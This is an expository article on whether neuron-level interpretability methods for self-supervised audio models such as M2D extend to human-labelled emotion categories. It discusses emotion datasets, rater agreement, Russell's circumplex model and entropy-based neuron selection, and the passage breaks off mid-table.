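# Do neuron-level findings in audio models carry over to human-labelled emotion categories?

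## The question and the audio models it concerns

Neuron-level analysis is the study of a neural network's individual units. A researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records which units respond to which labels, and may then switch some of those units off to see what the network gets wrong. In audio, early results concerned attributes that are easy to name and fairly easy to check. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024), for instance, describes units whose activity correlates with speech sounds, the speaker's gender and pitch. Researchers have since applied the same kind of analysis to clips labelled with emotions such as anger and sadness, but it is less clear how much of the earlier success carries over to these labels.

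The question arises from *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026), which examined Masked Modeling Duo (M2D), a model trained on about two million unlabelled sound clips. When the researchers ran acted speech from the CREMA-D dataset through M2D, 22 neurons were specific to both anger and happiness. They compared this pattern with the circumplex, a psychological model that arranges emotions around a circle by pleasantness and activation. Anger and happiness differ in pleasantness but are both high in activation, and the researchers report a partial match. The network may have learned part of the human ordering of emotions from sound alone, or the overlap may arise because angry and happy actors both raise their voices.

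### Spectrograms, layers, neurons and representations

A recording is a single line that traces air pressure over time. Many audio models work instead from a spectrogram, a grid with time running across and frequency running up, in which each cell holds the energy of one frequency band at one moment. A low hum appears as a strip near the bottom and a hiss as a haze near the top. For the model M2D, *Masked Modeling Duo* (Niizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) used 80 bands between 50 and 8,000 hertz and took a reading every 10 milliseconds, so six seconds of sound fill a grid of 80 by 608 numbers. It then cut this grid into 190 square patches, arranged in five rows of 38.

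The patches then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, combining information from different patches. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, identified by its layer and position, and its activation is one number. M2D has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. Kawamura and colleagues count a neuron as firing when its activation is above zero.

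A representation is the whole vector of activations that a model produces for an input at a given layer. M2D's last layer gives 768 numbers per patch. Niizumi and colleagues concatenate the five patches in each column and average over time, which turns a clip into one point with 3,840 coordinates. Clips that the network processes similarly land near each other, so researchers can speak of a representation's geometry, meaning how its points are arranged. A pattern may be clear in that arrangement even if no single neuron carries it, so claims about geometry and claims about neurons need separate evidence.

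### Three kinds of model, and where emotion words enter

For the interpretation of an emotion neuron, it matters a good deal at what stage human words for emotion came into the model's training.

A self-supervised audio model learns without human labels, by predicting hidden parts of audio. M2D's training hides a random 70% of the input patches. One network encodes the visible patches and predicts the vectors that a second network computes from the hidden ones. The second network's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's. The training error is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the predicted and actual vectors, so it is zero when they point the same way. The clips come from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, but M2D's training does not use the labels.

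Two older speech models follow the same principle with different prediction tasks. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) starts from the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram. It hides about half of the time steps and trains the network to pick out the true segment at each one from among 100 distractors from the same utterance. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) uses a clustering program to sort short frames of sound into 100 groups by acoustic similarity, then trains the network to predict the group of each hidden frame. A further round clusters the network's own intermediate vectors into 500 groups and trains on those. Both teams used audiobook recordings by volunteers, from 960 hours up to 60,000. Readers of novels act out feelings, so the recordings contain acoustic traces of emotion, but researchers introduce the emotion categories only after training, when they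 sort the activations by the labels on a test set.

Input normalisation matters for the raised-voice explanation. Baevski and colleagues normalise the waveform to unit variance, which removes a clip's overall loudness but not the harsher timbre of a shout. Niizumi and colleagues scale every spectrogram by the same two constants, so a loud clip stays loud in M2D.

The second kind of model is one of these encoders trained further on emotion labels. For *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), a system for animating faces, developers turned a large wav2vec 2.0 model into a classifier with six categories: anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral and sadness. The training data included clips from CREMA-D. People supplied these categories, and the training pushes the model's layers to separate them.

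Such training can also change which information the model uses. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained two versions of a wav2vec 2.0 model on podcast speech that people had rated for arousal (how activated the speaker sounds), valence (how pleasant the state seems) and dominance. In one version they updated the main layers; in the other they froze those layers and trained only an output stage. They then transcribed the test clips and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice, so that any remaining emotion was in the words. They measured agreement with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none. For valence, the updated version scored .634 on the original recordings and the frozen one .592. On the synthesised speech, those scores fell to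 .386 and .015, and both versions scored close to zero for arousal. A valence neuron in a fine-tuned encoder may therefore respond to the speaker's words as much as to how they sound.

Large audio-language models, the third kind, take in speech together with a written question and answer in text. Developers build them by joining an audio encoder to a language model already trained on text. According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), the encoder is typically Whisper, a speech model trained on 680,000 hours of weakly supervised speech. The language model learns from ordinary text that emotion words such as "furious" and "angry" are related, before it receives any audio. Fine-tuning can add emotion-labelled clips. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (Kimi Team, 2025) lists five emotion datasets for this, about 50 hours in total, including IEMOCAP and MELD.

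Emotion words also entered the training of Audio Flamingo 3's encoder. Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Flamingo 3*, retrained Whisper's encoder on written captions. To gather material for the captions, they prompted an earlier model to describe each speaker's "pitch, emotion, mood, speed". They later trained the full model on MELD, on the podcast corpus MSP-Podcast, and on questions about speakers' emotions in IEMOCAP. Less is known about Qwen2.5-Omni's training data. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the data for pre-training and for text answers only by type, such as audio paired with text, and names no emotion dataset for either.

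Unmodified Whisper may contribute little to answering this question. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could not recover emotion from Whisper's encoders. Whisper was then retrained, partly on emotion scores generated by another AI model, Gemini Flash 2.0, so it learned the human categories partly through that model.

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for emotion neurons in the language-model half of these three audio-language models. They tested on IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast. Kimi-Audio's training data include two of those corpora and Audio Flamingo 3's include all three. Even if the developers excluded the test clips, both models were trained to classify speech by these corpora's labels. Emotion neurons in such models can help show how a network performs a task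 it was trained to do, but models like M2D are needed to study whether anything like an emotion category forms without training on emotion labels.

### Three senses of transfer

"Carrying over" from pitch to emotion can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The method carries over in the least demanding sense, which is that it still finds selective neurons when the labels are emotions. M2D has neurons specific to each of CREMA-D's six classes, 172 per class on average. This test is easy to pass because a rule that keeps the most selective one per cent of neurons will return some neurons for almost any set of labels, including poor ones.

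The neurons themselves may carry over to other datasets, tasks or senses. Kawamura and colleagues found that neurons specific to female voices overlapped between a set of celebrity recordings and CREMA-D, as did those specific to male voices. For pitch, they found that neurons for the same octave overlapped between two collections of synthesiser notes made by different methods. They ran no such comparison for emotion, where all the overlaps lie within CREMA-D. Zhao and colleagues did test whether emotion neurons carried over between datasets in one of their audio-language models, and found that the transfer was partial and uneven. They tested only emotion recognition. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) concerns models that produce speech, and *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) concerns mechanisms that two senses might share.

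Finally, the interpretation may carry over, so that "this neuron responds to anger" deserves the same confidence as "this neuron responds to high notes". This is the hardest claim to accept. A synthesiser fixes the pitch of a note in advance, so anyone who doubts a pitch neuron can play the same instrument an octave higher and record the neuron's response. But nobody can make a voice angrier without changing its sound. Any neuron in M2D that responds to anger must respond to something acoustic, and it is still unclear whether that is one cue, such as loudness, or the combination of cues that listeners use to recognise anger.

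Pitch and emotion are not cleanly separate inside a model either. *VocalGrad* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on clips about voice pitch and then tested it on conversational speech from MELD. The fine-tuned model called 25.8% of the clips joyful that the original model had called neutral. Its macro-F1, a score that weighs every emotion category equally, fell from 41.3 to 34.2. The fine-tuning may have changed how the model answers more than how it processes sound. Still, this result makes it rash to assume that a "joy" neuron in such a model has nothing to do with pitch.

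### Five claims that are easy to run together

Much of the difficulty in reading this literature comes from sliding between claims of different strength. An invented model and the label "anger" help to keep them apart:

1. The label can be decoded. A simple classifier that receives the model's representation of each clip tells angry speech from other speech nine times out of ten.
2. A neuron is selective for the label. Unit 1,204 in layer 7 fires on 80% of the angry clips and on 5% of the others.
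3. The model uses that neuron. With the unit set to zero, the model misses half of the angry clips and does as well as before on the sad ones.
4. The geometry resembles a human one. The centroid of the angry clips, meaning their average representation, lies near the centroid for fear and far from the one for calm, much as people rate these emotions.
5. The feature represents the emotion. The unit fires for anger whether the speaker shouts or speaks in a cold whisper, and stays silent for a shout of delight.

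Suppose that unit 1,204 measures only loudness, and that the actors shouted when the script called for anger. The classifier succeeds because loudness predicts the label. The unit is selective because few of the other clips are loud. Setting it to zero impairs the recognition of anger because the model relies on loudness specifically for that label. The centroids also fall into a familiar order, from loud emotions to quiet ones, and a second acoustic cue that happened to correlate with pleasantness could spread them into a rough circle. Yet a whispered threat doesn't activate the unit, and a cheering football crowd does. All of the first four items are true of this model, but the unit does not represent anger, so the first four do not entail the last, even together.

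Published results show similar gaps. Niizumi and colleagues report that a linear classifier on M2D's frozen representation identifies the right emotion for 73.0% of CREMA-D test clips, compared with about 17% for guessing among six classes. This shows that emotion can be decoded from the representation, but not which neurons carry the information. Zhao and colleagues chose neurons by a standard measure of selectivity for each emotion. In two of their three models, deactivating these neurons did no particular harm to recognition of that emotion, so a model does not necessarily use its selective neurons.

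A model can also use a feature that only correlates with the label. In the podcast data of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, utterances with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −.142). Their fine-tuned model predicted lower valence for neutral sentences when they contained a negation (.450 on average, against .565 without one), even though a negation doesn't always make a sentence less positive. Saying that a flight was not commercial, for example, doesn't make it less pleasant. They suspect that the model had learned the correlation.

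In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained text models to place emotions on a circle. The arrangement was easier to interpret, but the models did worse than conventional ones at telling fine-grained emotions apart. Training can thus impose a circle, and a model may separate emotions better without one. Testing whether a feature represents an emotion requires clips in which the emotion is expressed without its usual sound, such as quiet anger and loud joy.

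## What emotion labels and the circumplex model record

An "anger" label in a dataset may refer to the intended emotion, which a script or director told an actor to portray, the perceived emotion, which listeners report, or the felt emotion, which is the speaker's own state at the time. An actor can try to sound angry, strike most listeners as annoyed, and feel bored. A neuron that responds to "anger" in one of these senses won't necessarily respond to it in the others.

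### What the five main datasets label

Five datasets recur in this research. Four of them came up earlier, and the fifth is the Toronto Emotional Speech Set (TESS).

| Dataset | Speech | What the category label records |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91 actors performing set sentences | Intended emotion, with separate ratings of perceived emotion |
| TESS | Two actresses performing set sentences | Intended emotion, in clips that listeners mostly recognised |
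| IEMOCAP | Ten actors in scripted and improvised scenes | Perceived emotion |
| MELD | Actors in the television comedy *Friends* | Perceived emotion |
| MSP-Podcast | People talking on podcasts | Perceived emotion |

None of these labels records what the speaker felt, which is a limitation because much of the evidence for the circumplex comes from people describing their own moods.

CREMA-D allows a direct comparison of intended and perceived emotion. It has 7,442 clips in six categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, recruited 2,443 raters online. Each rater judged 30 clips with sound alone, 30 with the picture alone and 30 with both. Raters picked the intended emotion 40.9% of the time from sound alone, 58.2% from the picture alone and 63.6% from both together. Neutral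 clips were the easiest and sad ones the hardest. Raters recognised anger and happiness well from a single channel, but they needed both sound and picture for disgust and fear.

In CREMA-D, 40.9% of audio-only judgements matched the script, which is well above chance but still means that most disagreed with it. If a researcher takes the labels from the script, an "anger neuron" is one that fires when actors were trying to sound angry, even though listeners often heard something else in those clips.

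Trained classifiers are more accurate than the raters. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Mocanu, Tapu and Zaharia, 2021) reports 64.92% accuracy on CREMA-D, about 24 points above human listeners, and the classifier that Niizumi and colleagues trained on M2D's representation is more accurate still. A classifier learns from thousands of labelled clips how these particular actors carried out their instructions, and the raters had no such practice, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it recognises emotion better than people do. Some of what the classifier uses may be habits of performance that listeners don't hear as emotion.

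TESS is a narrower set. Abbaschian, Sierra-Sosa and Elmaghraby (2021), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Emotion Recognition, from Databases to Models*, report that its makers asked 56 students to identify the emotion in each sentence and kept the sentences with over 66% confidence. According to Belaref, Sadok and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect*, all 2,800 clips use the phrase "Say the word" followed by one of 200 target words. Two actresses, aged 26 and 64, recorded the clips. With only two speakers, it is hard to tell a neuron for sadness from a neuron for the way one actress performs sadness.

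For IEMOCAP, pairs of actors played out scenarios designed to provoke anger, happiness, sadness and frustration. The survey *Multimodal Federated Learning* reports that the recordings total around 12 hours and that several annotators gave each one a category and ratings of valence, activation and dominance. According to Abbaschian and colleagues, the labels also include disgust, fear, excitement and surprise, so the annotators evidently heard emotions that the scenarios were not designed to provoke.

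MELD's annotators watched the scenes, so its labels reflect faces, words and plot as well as voices. An audio model may miss one of these labels because the evidence for it isn't in the sound. MSP-Podcast is the only one of the five with spontaneous speech. Belaref and colleagues report that it contains 151,654 speaking turns, or almost 238 hours, with both categories and dimensional ratings.

### How far raters agree

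A perceived label normally combines several people's judgements, and those judgements differ. Abbaschian and colleagues give the example of a voice that one person tags as angry and another as excited. The two raters agree that the speaker is worked up but disagree about whether the feeling is pleasant, so the difference reflects more than carelessness.

Researchers often report agreement as Fleiss' kappa:

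κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of rater pairs that chose the same label, and Pₑ is the share that would do so by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure calculated from disagreements, and a common recommendation is an alpha of at least .667.

Agreement on emotional speech often falls short of that. Burmania (2016) studied 648 videos from MSP-IMPROV, a corpus of acted conversations, with an average of 28 raters per video. Kappa was .42, and removing the less reliable ratings raised it to .57. If two raters would agree a quarter of the time by chance, those values would mean that pairs agreed on about 57% of the videos before the removal and 68% after.

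Dataset builders and users can also drop the clips on which people disagree. Belaref and colleagues kept only those MSP-Podcast turns where more than half of the raters agreed, and balanced the numbers across four emotions. This left 9,673 turns, or about 6% of the corpus, though the balancing accounts for part of the loss. This kind of selection gives cleaner labels but less ordinary speech. Anikin, Bååth and Persson (2017), in *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire*, point out that the usual procedure for acted recordings favours sounds that express one emotion as transparently as possible and leaves out mixtures, such as the fear, anger and pain of someone in a fight. A neuron can appear highly selective on such clips but be much less selective on everyday speech.

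### Russell's experiments with words

The circumplex came from data on printed words rather than voices. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980), 36 students at the University of British Columbia worked with words printed in English.

Russell's 36 students first sorted 28 words, such as "happy", "tense" and "droopy", into eight categories: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. They then arranged the categories around a circle, with opposite feelings across from each other and similar ones close together. Ten students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted, ignoring starting point and direction. Eight items have 2,520 such orders, so ten matches are very unlikely to be chance. Most of the other students came close. The median correlation between a student's distances and the predicted ones was .80, though the lowest was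 .19.

Russell turned the sorting results into positions by giving the categories evenly spaced angles, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, and so on round to contentment at 315°. If each student's choice for a word is drawn as an arrow of length one pointing towards the chosen category, the word's position is the average of the 36 arrows.

Take "excited". Two students put it under pleasure, 29 under excitement and five under arousal. The horizontal and vertical averages are

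x = (2 × 1 + 29 × 0.707 + 5 × 0) / 36 = 0.625

y = (2 × 0 + 29 × 0.707 + 5 × 1) / 36 = 0.708

The direction of this average arrow is arctan(0.708 / 0.625), the reported angle of 48.6°. Its length, √(0.625² + 0.708²) or about .94, is the precision, P. P would be 1 if every student had chosen the same category and 0 if the choices had cancelled out. Across the 28 words, P ranged from .71 to .97.

The students disagreed more about "angry". Twenty-one chose arousal, five excitement, five distress, three misery and two depression. By the same calculation, the word falls at about 99°, almost at the top of the circle, with a precision of .75. "Happy" is at 7.8°, close to pure pleasure. The two words are therefore about a quarter of a circle apart, which makes them unrelated.

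This complicates the comparison that Kawamura and colleagues drew between the circumplex and M2D's shared neurons for anger and happiness. In that scaling, "happy" is barely an aroused state. Its arousal is higher when people rate the words separately for pleasure and arousal, and an actor asked to sound happy in a short sentence may well aim for something nearer to "excited", which is only about 50° from "angry". Whether the neuron overlap matches the circumplex depends on which word the researcher chooses to represent the dataset's label.

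Two of CREMA-D's six categories, disgust and neutral, have no counterpart among the 28 words. Russell suggests that a neutral feeling belongs at the centre of the circle, so it has no angle. A researcher has to get disgust's position from another study.

The method also partly assumed its result, because Russell told the students to make a circle and took the categories' angles from the theory. He therefore repeated the exercise in ways that did not assume a circle. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the 28 words into groups by similarity, first into 4 groups and then into 7, 10 and 13. A scaling program placed words close together if students had often grouped them together. The program's error measure, called stress, fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, but only to .053 with three, so two dimensions were enough. The words again formed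 a ring. Russell made a third map from ratings of each word for pleasure and arousal. Any two of these maps shared 94% or 95% of their variance.

Finally, in the only part of the work that concerns felt emotion, 343 students rated how well each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. Two components captured 45.8% of the variance in the words under study, and their plot resembled the earlier maps. The remaining variance included measurement error, differences in how people used the rating scale, and other content. Feldman later proposed that arousal matters less in reports of one's own mood than in judgements about words, so the two kinds of evidence may differ despite this resemblance.

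The result has held up in other languages. *Studying affect among the Chinese* (Yik, 2009) describes a circular order in Chinese speakers' reports of remembered moments, and further tests in Spanish, Japanese and Korean. The summary of evidence for the two dimensions in *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) covers self-reports, word meanings across many cultures, and ratings of faces, but does not mention voices.

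### When a two-dimensional plot is a circumplex

The psychometrician Louis Guttman introduced the term "circumplex" in 1954 for variables that fall in a circular order within a space of few dimensions. A two-dimensional plot is not enough to show a circumplex, because a computer can draw any set of representations in two dimensions by finding the two directions along which they vary most.

The circular order of emotions is visible in their similarities. Suppose eight emotions are evenly spaced around a circle, and the similarity of two emotions is the cosine of the angle between them. Going round the circle from excitement, the similarities to excitement are 1, .71, 0, −.71, −1, −.71, 0 and .71. They fall until depression, the opposite emotion, and then rise again. If the emotions lay on a line from quiet to loud, the similarities would fall and never rise again. If they formed two clumps,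 similarity would be high within each clump and low between them. A line or two clumps can also produce a tidy two-dimensional plot in which one axis correlates with arousal.

A circumplex also requires the emotions to be spread around the perimeter instead of bunching near the axes, so no particular pair of axes is special. Russell notes that rotating the axes by 45° replaces pleasure and arousal with two other pairs of opposites, excitement against depression and distress against contentment, and that these describe the emotions equally well. A direction in a model's representation that tracks arousal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a circumplex.

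The number of emotions also limits how well a circular arrangement can be tested. Any three points that are not in a line lie on some circle. Four emotions have only three possible circular orders, so a model that ordered them at random would be right a third of the time. Only four CREMA-D categories (anger, fear, happiness and sadness) have counterparts among Russell's words, so their order alone is a very weak test. Statistical tests that also use the distances can extract more information from the same data, but no method can recover a detailed circle from four points.

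### Rival accounts and their evidence from the voice

The circumplex is one theory among several, and its rivals make different predictions about what a listener, or a network, should find in speech.

Basic-emotion theory, associated above all with Paul Ekman, holds that a small set of emotions, such as anger, fear and sadness, each have their own inherited form of expression. The theory's best vocal evidence comes from isolated communities with little exposure to Western media. In the studies that Anikin and colleagues review, listeners in these communities identified the emotion in Westerners' non-linguistic sounds, such as laughs and screams, more often than chance. People do slightly better with speakers from their own group, which suggests that culture also plays a part. Further support comes from earlier experiments, described in *The perception of caricatured emotion in voice* (Whiting,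 Kotz and colleagues, 2020), in which a recording changed in even steps from one emotion to another. Listeners' perception jumped at a boundary instead of changing evenly, which is easier to explain with categories than with a smooth circle.

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue for many more categories, with gradual transitions between them. In a study they ran with colleagues, listeners distinguished 24 kinds of emotion in brief vocal bursts. Anikin and colleagues cite studies in which people recognised at least eight emotions from non-linguistic sounds, and perhaps as many as 14 to 16. But when there are many options, listeners can do better than chance and still be wrong most of the time. In *Sensory Modality Shapes the Representational Structure of Emotion Recognition*, Chege, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave students 14 labels for acted, meaningless speech. The students were right 31.9%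 of the time from the voice alone. Chance would be about 7%, so the voices carried a lot of information.

Johnny Fontaine and colleagues argue for four dimensions: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability. As Belaref and colleagues summarise the argument, two dimensions fit the data well but do not cover the full range of emotions. For example, "afraid" is only about 20° from "angry" on Russell's circle, by the arithmetic above, yet angry people tend to feel in control of a situation and frightened people do not. The evidence from voices is indirect. When Chege and colleagues mapped listeners' errors, stress fell from .26 in two dimensions to .15 in three, so the two-dimensional map left out a good deal, though the missing dimension was not necessarily control. Russell's answer to such proposals was that additional dimensions describe the causes and consequences of an emotion and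 not the emotion itself.

Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion moves further from fixed categories. It holds that a person makes an episode of anger or fear by interpreting a more basic bodily state, using learned concepts and the situation. Russell (2003) takes a related position in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, where core affect is the simple experience of feeling good or bad, energised or drained. A person can experience it as a mood without attributing it to anything, or can attribute it to some cause, which begins an emotional episode. On this account, the circumplex describes core affect, and something else has to turn an unpleasant, aroused state into anger.

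The strongest vocal evidence for this account again comes from a remote community, the Himba of Namibia. Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues played Western vocalisations to Himba listeners and let them describe the sounds freely. The listeners did not use the expected emotion words, although their answers reflected valence and, to some extent, arousal. Anikin and colleagues note that in several studies, including this one, people sometimes hesitated to name an emotion but confidently called the sound a laugh or a scream. Much of the disagreement with the basic-emotion studies seems to come from the task, because listeners who choose between a few given labels can often reach the right one by telling pleasant from unpleasant.

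These theories affect what one should expect to find in M2D's neurons. If emotion categories are present in the sound, a network that has only processed sound could learn them. If listeners supply the categories from their own concepts, it might learn arousal and some valence but nothing that corresponds to anger. No pattern of neurons in M2D could settle which theory is right, because the theories are about people.

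### How people judge the similarity of voices

Comparing a model with human listeners requires data on how people hear voices, and there is much less of this than data on words. Russell could cite one study of vocal expression, by Green and Cliff in 1975, which found a pleasantness dimension and a second related to arousal. Anikin and colleagues point out that it used just 11 sounds, one per emotion, all recitations of letters of the alphabet.

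Anikin and colleagues used 132 real vocalisations from online videos of people in situations such as lifting weights, watching a friend fall over or unblocking a toilet. In their first experiment, 64 speakers of English, Swedish or Russian named each sound (a laugh, a moan) and the emotion behind it (amusement, pain). Two sounds counted as similar if people often gave them the same name. Participants named the sounds faster, with more certainty and with more agreement than they named the emotions. A "scream" could express fear, pain, delight or surprise, and the name English speakers gave a sound predicted their choice of emotion only about 60% of the time.

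In the second experiment, a new group of 241 people compared the sounds without using words. They heard three at a time and picked the two that were most alike. Instructions that stayed on the screen throughout told them to judge by the caller's emotional state, but their choices correlated more strongly with the names for the sounds (r = 0.69 for the English version and 0.73 for the Swedish) than with the names for the emotions (0.50 and 0.57). Laughs and cries formed separate groups, and the other sounds ran from sighs and moans to screams, roughly in order of pitch.

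Similarities based on emotion names correlated at .77 to .87 from one language to another, about the same as those based on sound names (.80 to .85). This suggests that the emotion names did not give noisier data, which would have lowered their correlation with other measures. A better explanation is that people who try to compare emotions by ear compare types of sound to a large extent. The effect may be weaker for speech, because the spoken sentences in CREMA-D are less distinctive than laughs and screams. But if people group voices partly by how they sound, a network that does the same may still be grouping them as people do.

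Chege and colleagues used speech from ten professional actors, who expressed 14 emotions in meaningless phrases. A group of 131 students chose a label after hearing the voice, seeing the face, or both. The researchers analysed only the wrong answers. For each emotion, they calculated how these answers were distributed over the other labels, and they treated two emotions as similar if their distributions correlated. They then asked whether emotions of opposite valence were less similar than emotions of the same valence.

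They were when students could see the actor. The difference was 0.28 for the face alone and 0.24 for face and voice together. For the voice alone it was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Students who only heard the clips often mistook pride for irritation or anger, and joy for fear. Random responding can't explain these errors, because two halves of the sample produced similar patterns of error for voices (a corrected correlation of .86). The patterns for voices and faces were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .10.

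The researchers suggest that listeners confuse emotions with similar arousal, but they did not measure arousal, so this remains a hypothesis. They also used only six portrayals of each emotion per condition and did not match the actors between conditions. Subject to these limits, the finding complicates any study that uses the circumplex as its standard for an audio model. Valence is one of the circumplex's two dimensions, but these listeners' errors showed no trace of it. A network that confused voices exactly as these listeners did would therefore match Russell's circle poorly.

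Whiting and colleagues blended cries of anger, disgust, fear and pleasure on the vowel "ah" with neutral versions, from 25% emotion up to an exaggerated 125%, and equalised the energy and duration of all the sounds. Ten listeners still gave higher arousal ratings as each emotion grew stronger, so they must have relied on cues other than loudness, such as pitch and timbre. Valence ratings changed less consistently. Stronger anger and disgust sounded more unpleasant, but for fear this was clear only with the male speaker, and stronger pleasure did not sound more pleasant.

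## Neurons that respond to emotion classes in a self-supervised audio model

Before 2026, researchers studying single neurons in audio models mostly worked with attributes simpler than emotion. *AND* (2024) introduced Audio Network Dissection, which finds the recordings that activate a neuron most strongly and uses a language model to describe what they have in common. Its results suggest that audio models distinguish sounds more by basic acoustic features than by abstract concepts, which is a reason for caution about a neuron labelled "anger".

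*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* starts from labels instead. It examines MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT trained on 960 hours of read speech. In each short frame of speech, a neuron counts as active if its output is among the largest 1% in its layer. The researchers assign a neuron to a group, such as female speakers, if it is active more often than chance for at least 80% of the speech sounds in that group. They then discard neurons that also qualify for another group.

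The researchers tested whether a model uses these neurons by taking a version fine-tuned to identify speakers and erasing the contribution of one gender's neurons. Without the male neurons, the error rate rose by 22.43 points for men and 2.24 for women. Without the female neurons, it rose by 18.58 points for women and 4.1 for men. Each deletion mainly raised errors for its own group, so the result can't be due to one set of neurons being more important in general. The lists of neurons for gender and pitch overlapped noticeably, as expected, because women's voices are higher on average.

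*Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) replaces the labels for speech sounds with groups that a clustering program finds in a model's own features. Some neurons were active for every group, so they seem to respond to speech in general. The researchers again removed all neurons shared between groups. Because this leaves each neuron in at most one group, it can't show whether anger and happiness have neurons in common. The method that Kawamura and colleagues applied to M2D keeps the shared neurons.

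### The entropy score

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) devised the method in *Language-Specific Neurons* to find neurons in language models that respond to text in particular languages. Kawamura and colleagues replaced the languages with classes of sound and called their version Audio Activation Probability Entropy.

For each neuron, let P(c) be the proportion of clips in class c on which its activation is above zero. Dividing by the sum over all classes turns these proportions into shares that add up to 1:

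p(c) = P(c) / Σ P(c′)

The score is the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

H is zero if the neuron fires for only one class and highest if it fires equally often for all classes. With six classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is log 6, or about 1.792.

Suppose that one neuron fires on 80% of angry clips and on 4% of the clips in each of the other five classes. The proportions happen to add up to 1, so the shares are .80 and five times .04:

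H = −(.80 log .80 + 5 × .04 log .04) = .179 + .644 = .82

A less selective neuron fires on 60% of angry clips and 48% of the clips in each other class. Its shares are .20 for anger and .16 for each of the other five classes, which gives H = 1.788, almost the maximum. The higher firing rate for anger hardly affects the score.

A neuron can also get a fairly low score while responding to two classes. If it fires on 40% of angry clips, 40% of happy clips and 5% of the clips in each other class, H is 1.33. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) accordingly describes low-scoring neurons in text models as responding mainly to one or two languages.

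The division discards how often a neuron fires overall. A neuron that fires on 0.8% of angry clips and 0.04% of the others gets the same .82 as the first example, although it would fire on only about ten angry clips in CREMA-D. The method therefore needs a separate check on how often each neuron fires.

The score also depends on which classes the researcher includes. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) makes this point about languages. Suppose CREMA-D also contained surprise and excitement, and the neuron for anger and happiness fired on 40% of those clips too. Its score would rise from 74% of the maximum to 83%, and it might no longer count as selective, even though the network had not changed.

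M2D computes a neuron's activation separately for each patch of the spectrogram, and Kawamura and colleagues do not explain how the audio version reduces these values to one per clip. A neuron that fires briefly in every clip would look inactive if they averaged the values and constantly active if they took the largest.

### The filters

Kawamura and colleagues use the scores to list the neurons for each class in three steps. They exclude the 5% of neurons with the least activity, keep those with the lowest entropy, and assign to each class the neurons whose activation probability for that class is in the top 5%. In the second step, they keep the lowest 1% by entropy for most datasets, including CREMA-D, and the lowest 2% for two datasets with about 50 classes each.

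The wording does not make clear what the final 5% is a percentage of. If it meant 5% of the neurons that survived the entropy step, each emotion would get about 18 neurons, but the reported average is 172. That average makes more sense under the original rule. Tang and colleagues set a threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities and count a neuron as specific to every language for which its activation probability exceeds that threshold. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) states that one neuron may therefore belong to several languages, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) likewise notes that shared neurons still count as "specific" to each language.

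The entropy step selects 1% of M2D's 36,864 neurons, which gives a pool of about 369. If Kawamura and colleagues removed the least active neurons before taking the 1%, the pool would be about 350, which makes little difference. The same calculation works for the original study, in which Tang and colleagues selected around 23,000 neurons from a model with 2.29 million.

Six emotions with an average of 172 neurons each give 1,032 neuron-emotion assignments, or 2.8 emotions per neuron across the 369 neurons. If some of those neurons passed the threshold for no emotion, the average among the rest is higher. These figures assume the reported average refers to the emotion labels. Kawamura and colleagues also sorted CREMA-D by gender, but they treat emotion as its main labelling. In Tang and colleagues' largest model, the lists for seven languages add up to 34,527 assignments, or about 1.5 languages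 per neuron.

The typical "class-specific" neuron for emotion in M2D is specific to nearly half of the six emotion classes. A neuron counts as specific to anger if it fires often for angry clips and unevenly across the six classes, even if it fires as often or more for another emotion.

### Coverage in two models

Kawamura and colleagues compared M2D with a network of the same architecture that they trained from scratch to predict AudioSet's labels. They ran both on eight datasets. Coverage is the share of classes that have neurons specific to them.

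| Dataset | Classes | Neurons per class, M2D | Neurons per class, supervised | Coverage, M2D | Coverage, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Emotions | 172.0 | 98.7 | 100% | 100% |
| VoxForge | Languages | 199.2 | 106.7 | 100% | 100% |
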